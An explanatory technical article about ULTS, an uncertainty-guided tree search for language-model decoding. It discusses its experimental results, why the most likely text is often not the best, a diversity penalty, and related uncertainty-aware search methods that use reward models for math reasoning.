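In both 2024 versions, Grosse and colleagues report that ULTS found texts of equal or higher likelihood with fewer expansions, whatever the choice of k_max and k. This statement applies to the tests on Wikipedia, CNN Daily Mail and TL;DR, but not to the July translation test, where ULTS with α = 0.0001 lost to beam search. Grosse repeats the statement in the thesis, but in the caption to the main results there, Grosse says only that ULTS is ahead of the other methods "in low-budget settings".

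The claim that ULTS finds more probable texts than beam search is easier to defend when it is limited to small search budgets. With a large enough budget, beam search and A* also find very probable texts, and no method can find a text more probable than the best one in the tree, so the gap must eventually close. The thesis extends some tests to a k_max of 100 or 200, but there is little reason to run such large searches for translation, because BLEU gets worse as k_max grows. On BLEURT, a trained model's rating of how closely a text matches a human reference, ULTS also did well with a small k_max and worse with a larger one. On ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human one, Grosse found a generally good balance between score and expansions, though again more likely texts did not always score higher.

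All the language models in these tests date from 2019 to 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. There seem to be no published tests of ULTS on newer models or by other groups. The results may not carry over unchanged to newer models, because the best α and the savings both depend on how concentrated a model's next-token distributions are.

The more recent *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* gives some reason for caution. It tests UATS, a different method with a similar name, which uses a trained model to estimate uncertainty about the quality of reasoning steps and opens more branches where that uncertainty is high. On models trained to follow instructions, UATS matched beam search but did not beat it. On models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it made results worse, and the harm grew with the amount of computation.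 The paper suggests that this happens because the search reaches partial texts unlike those the uncertainty model was trained on.

ULTS has no trained uncertainty model. Its uncertainty is about likelihood, and the language model computes the exact value once the search expands a node. A similar mismatch is still possible because the empirical prior comes from greedy continuations, while ULTS is meant to explore branches that greedy search would never visit.

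## Why uncertainty matters when a language model searches

### The argument in four premises

The case that Grosse and colleagues make for ULTS in the October 2024 version comes down to four premises:

1. With limited computation, a search cannot know which partial text has the best continuation.
2. It takes little extra computation to form a belief about this.
3. A search that acts on the belief needs fewer expansions.
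4. A more likely text is worth finding.

Kristiadi and co-authors hypothesize that tracking uncertainty helps, and most of their experiments test the claim about expansions. They rely mainly on common practice in translation and summarization to support the value of likely texts.

The most likely continuation is unknown for almost any text of useful length, except when a single text has a likelihood above 0.5. The probabilities of all complete texts add up to 1, so no other text can be as likely. For example, if a model gives every token of a 50-token text a probability of 0.99, the text has a likelihood of 0.99^50, or about 0.61. Greedy search finds this text, and no other text can have a likelihood above about 0.39. This might happen when a model reproduces memorized text.

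The belief takes little computation because ULTS uses the same distribution of Δ for all nodes at a given depth. Grosse defends this in the thesis by comparing it to Bayesian neural networks, where researchers usually give all the weights the same simple Gaussian prior for convenience. The comparison is only partly reassuring because a neural network's prior matters less as data accumulate, while ULTS never revises its distribution of Δ during a search. Even if the first 30 expansions show that the model is far more certain than the prior implied, the beliefs about the unopened branches stay the same.

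The experiments support the claim about expansions, at least for small search budgets. The value of a more likely text is much more doubtful, partly because of kinds of uncertainty that ULTS does not model.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

ULTS models computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about branches the search has not explored. For example, a model asked to name the capital of Australia could begin with "It is" or "The capital", and running the model a few more times would show which opening leads to the more probable answer.

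A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 should be correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9, but only 60% of its answers with that probability are correct. Searching the whole tree would confirm that "Sydney" is the model's most likely answer, even though the capital is Canberra. We could detect this miscalibration by comparing many answers with the facts, but not by searching further.

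Uncertainty can also concern the accuracy of an outside scorer. Many systems for mathematical reasoning use a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a partial solution. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which such a model scores a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. A search that follows the higher score continues from the wrong step, even though both scores are known exactly.

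### The most likely text is often not the best

In the thesis, Grosse acknowledges that people do not always prefer more likely texts and cites several studies on this. Ari Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that maximizing likelihood tends to produce bland, repetitive text, whereas human writing regularly includes words to which a model assigns low probability. In the same year, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used exact search to find a translation model's most likely outputs. For more than half of the sentences, the most likely translation was empty, a fault that beam search had hidden by failing to find the highest-scoring text.

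This is awkward for ULTS, which is meant to make such failures rarer. Most of its tests used a fixed length, so the search could not return an empty text. In the October 2024 translation test, where texts could end early, BLEU fell at larger widths while likelihood kept rising.

Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued in 2020 that a translation model's most likely translation has only a tiny share of the total probability and can be quite unlike its typical translations. The same is true of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But so many sequences have about 60 heads that one of them will almost certainly come up instead.

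Grosse and colleagues reply that calibration is a separate problem from search. This is reasonable, because a better-calibrated model would still need a search procedure. But it answers only part of the objection, because the probabilities in the coin example are exactly right and the most likely sequence is still nothing like a typical one. Better calibration alone might not make the most likely text good.

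Length is part of the problem, because shorter texts tend to have higher likelihoods. Suppose one translation has 5 tokens and a log-likelihood of −4, and another has 10 tokens and a log-likelihood of −6. The shorter one is more likely, but the longer one has a higher average log-likelihood per token (−0.6 against −0.8). Many beam search programs therefore divide the log-likelihood by the length, or by some power of it. ULTS assumes a fixed depth, and Grosse suggests that a later version could learn a distribution over text lengths from data.

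In the thesis, Grosse also suggests combining ULTS with nucleus sampling, whose randomness can help avoid the odd texts that sometimes have very high likelihoods. Grosse cites a theoretical analysis in which nucleus sampling is the best solution to a myopic version of robust likelihood maximization, which seeks results that hold up even if the model's probabilities are somewhat wrong. ULTS looks ahead but treats the model's probabilities as correct, so the two methods have complementary strengths.

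Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples a set of complete texts and returns the one with the highest expected utility, often the one most similar to the others, instead of searching for the most likely text. BOPRO, a 2025 method, also works with complete answers, but it uses Bayesian optimization to choose which earlier answers to show the model before the model writes the next one.

Premise 4 is safest to assume when high likelihood is itself the goal. Grosse lists several possible uses outside language, such as chemistry, feature selection and finding the most probable sequence given some evidence, but the only tests of ULTS outside language models so far are on artificial trees.

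### Changing the goal

Grosse and colleagues also reply that ULTS can search for something other than likelihood. In Bayesian decision theory, one chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so changing the utility changes the search. ULTS usually assigns a utility of 1 to a child with the highest v among its siblings and 0 otherwise, then averages this utility over the samples to get the acquisition function.

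In the October 2024 version, they tried this with a penalty for repetition. A child now wins a sample if it has the highest value of

log v + λ × d × log(diversity)

where d is the depth of the tree and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure diversity, they take the share of distinct sequences among all the two-token sequences in the text, do the same for three-token and four-token sequences, and multiply the three shares. A text without repetition has a diversity of 1.

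The formula has the same effect as multiplying v by diversity^(λd). With 100 tokens and λ = 0.2, the exponent is 20, so a text with half the diversity of another needs a v about a million times as high (2^20) to match its score. Spread over 100 tokens, this means a probability only about 15% higher per token.

Kristiadi and his co-authors used GPT-2 to continue 100 Wikipedia texts by 100 tokens each. ULTS had a k_max of 5, and beam search had a width of 5. They also measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a higher perplexity means a less likely text.

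| Method | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.16 | 0.33 |
| ULTS, no penalty | 1.16 | 0.33 |
| ULTS, λ = 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.55 |
| ULTS, λ = 0.4 | 1.45 | 0.74 |
| ULTS, λ = 1.0 | 1.55 | 0.83 |
| Contrastive search | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| Nucleus sampling | 3.69 | 0.82 |

Without the penalty, ULTS produces texts as repetitive as those from beam search. With the penalty at λ = 1.0, its texts are about as diverse as those from nucleus sampling, and its typical token still has a probability of about 0.65, compared with 0.27 for nucleus sampling.

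It is less clear that the texts are better. If very likely texts tend to be poor, low perplexity is not evidence of quality. The experiment had no human ratings, and it measured success partly by the same diversity score that the search rewarded.

Another limitation is that the diversity penalty covers only the tokens already in the tree, while ULTS has a probability distribution over the likelihood that later tokens will add. The search can therefore choose a branch that has been varied so far but is about to start repeating itself. It is easy to add diversity to the formula, but ULTS would also need a new prior to predict the diversity of later tokens.

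### When the score comes from a learned judge

In mathematical reasoning, the goal is a correct answer, and likelihood is at best a rough guide to correctness. Each node of the search tree is usually a whole reasoning step, and a trained model often scores it. Grosse and colleagues suggest in the October 2024 version that ULTS could be extended with beliefs about these external rewards.

This would make mistakes harder to correct. If ULTS overrates a branch, it wastes some expansions and then computes the true likelihoods. A judge's error can persist after any number of expansions, and a larger search has more chances to find a wrong step that the judge overrates. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of the field, names reward quality and computation as the two major bottlenecks and warns that extra search can lower accuracy when the rewards are imperfect.

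Song and colleagues measure a judge's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same step several times with different random parts of the network switched off. If the scores vary a lot, the step is probably unlike the judge's training data. In their example, the scores have a variance of 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, or standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.03.

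It isn't obvious how the search should use this information. An upper confidence bound with β = 1 gives the wrong step 0.85 + 0.18 = 1.03 and the correct step 0.76 + 0.03 = 0.79, so it strengthens the preference for the wrong one. Subtracting the standard deviations instead gives 0.67 and 0.73, which favors the correct step. Optimism makes sense in ULTS because an expansion reveals more of the true likelihood, but here nothing comparable corrects the judge's scores. Song and colleagues re-evaluate steps that look promising but uncertain, and use reinforcement learning to train a controller that allocates the computation.

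They also prove that ignoring the judge's uncertainty can lower the chance of success at every step. Suppose a solution has 10 steps, each with a 20% chance of including a candidate unlike the judge's training data. If the judge chooses wrongly in half of those cases, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is at least 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10 points. This loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. If the search averages over more and more versions of the judge as it goes on, the bound on the loss grows only like √(T log T).

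The second result assumes that the errors of the different versions cancel out on average. This assumption fails in the most worrying case, when nearly all of them rate a wrong step too highly. The proof also adds an uncertainty bonus to each candidate's score. Because the bonus is the same for all candidates at a step, it cannot change their ranking, so the theoretical gain comes from the averaging.

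Song and colleagues report consistently higher accuracy than other search methods on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME24. They do not mention ULTS in their discussion of related work. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports less encouraging results for a different method, also called UATS. That method's uncertainty model did well on new examples similar to its training data, but this was not enough to improve the search.

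### A test with numbers for small and large searches

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, studied a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer. They added ten small components to its last layer. After training, the components tend to give similar estimates on familiar material and different ones on unfamiliar material. The search draws a value for each candidate from this range of estimates, keeps the candidate with the highest value, and repeats the draw until it has enough different candidates. Like ULTS, the method extends Thompson sampling, but Yu and colleagues do not cite ULTS.

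They tested the method with Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of the generated solutions was correct:

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, no judge | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Search with an ordinary judge | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Search with an uncertainty-aware judge | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

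With 16 solutions, the uncertainty-aware judge removes nearly all the harm done by the ordinary one. But sampling 16 solutions with no judge works just as well and takes less computation, because the guided search generates eight candidates at every step for each solution it keeps. The uncertainty-aware judge helps most clearly at 8 solutions, while the ordinary judge is better with a single solution. Yu and colleagues also found that uncertainty gave little help on the harder MATH dataset, where the judge was poor.

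In another of their comparisons, drawing candidates at random, according to their probability of being the best, worked better than taking those most likely to be the best. Ranking them by upper confidence bounds did worse than ignoring uncertainty. The comparison may be relevant to ULTS, which takes the child that is most often best, one node at a time. If the advantage of random drawing carries over to likelihoods, a version that expands several nodes at once might do better by choosing them partly at random.

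In 2020, before ULTS, Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Hennig studied overconfidence in classifiers built from ReLU units, a common component of neural networks. Such classifiers can be almost certain about inputs that are nothing like their training data. The three researchers proved that even a Bayesian treatment of only the last layer reduces this overconfidence. ULTS does not address overconfidence in the language model, because it takes the model's probabilities as given. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a later version could use a Bayesian language model, which would also represent uncertainty about those probabilities.

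### Spending less where the branches agree

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, return to uncertainty about unsearched branches. They found that different continuations of the same partial solution are often near-duplicates. When candidate next steps are similar in meaning, the solutions that follow tend to be similar too, so exploring them all is wasteful.

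Their method, UAA, measures how much the candidates at a step differ. If they differ little, it keeps only the two with the highest scores and generates two continuations of each instead of the usual four. Otherwise it leaves the search unchanged. UAA still uses scores to judge which candidates are promising, and uses uncertainty only to set how many to explore.

To justify this, they calculate how many samples are enough to estimate the remaining uncertainty about the final answer:

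n ≥ (2 × min(L²U, R²/4) / ε² + 2R / (3ε)) × ln(2/δ)

U measures how much the candidates differ, L limits how fast the remaining uncertainty can change with their meaning, and R is the logarithm of the number of possible answers. With the number of samples the formula gives, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10 possible answers, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 41 samples when the candidates differ greatly and 10 when they are identical. UAA uses far fewer continuations, four and two, and Huang and colleagues treat the formula as a guideline.

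The largest saving came from Monte Carlo tree search with Qwen3-32B on MATH-500. Tokens per problem fell from about 134,000 to 14,000 and time from 3,030 to 338 seconds, while accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. This is an extreme case, since the unmodified search used more than twice as many tokens here as on the harder AIME24 problems. With beam search on the same model and dataset, tokens fell by 25% and accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.0%.

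Huang and colleagues cite ULTS as a method that uses uncertainty to guide search, but they do not build on it. Their method uses the current candidates to predict how varied the branches below them will be, and ULTS does not use this evidence.

Their results also offer some support for likelihood as a guide. They ran beam search with two scores, the judge's rating and the average log-probability of the tokens, which is likelihood corrected for length. On MATH-500 with Llama 3.1 8B, 59.3% of answers were correct with the judge and 57.0% with likelihood. With the stronger Qwen3-32B, 86.3% were correct with the judge and 86.7% with likelihood, so the model's own probabilities worked about as well as a separately trained judge. However, the final answer came from a majority vote among the solutions, so the most likely solution was not necessarily the best one.
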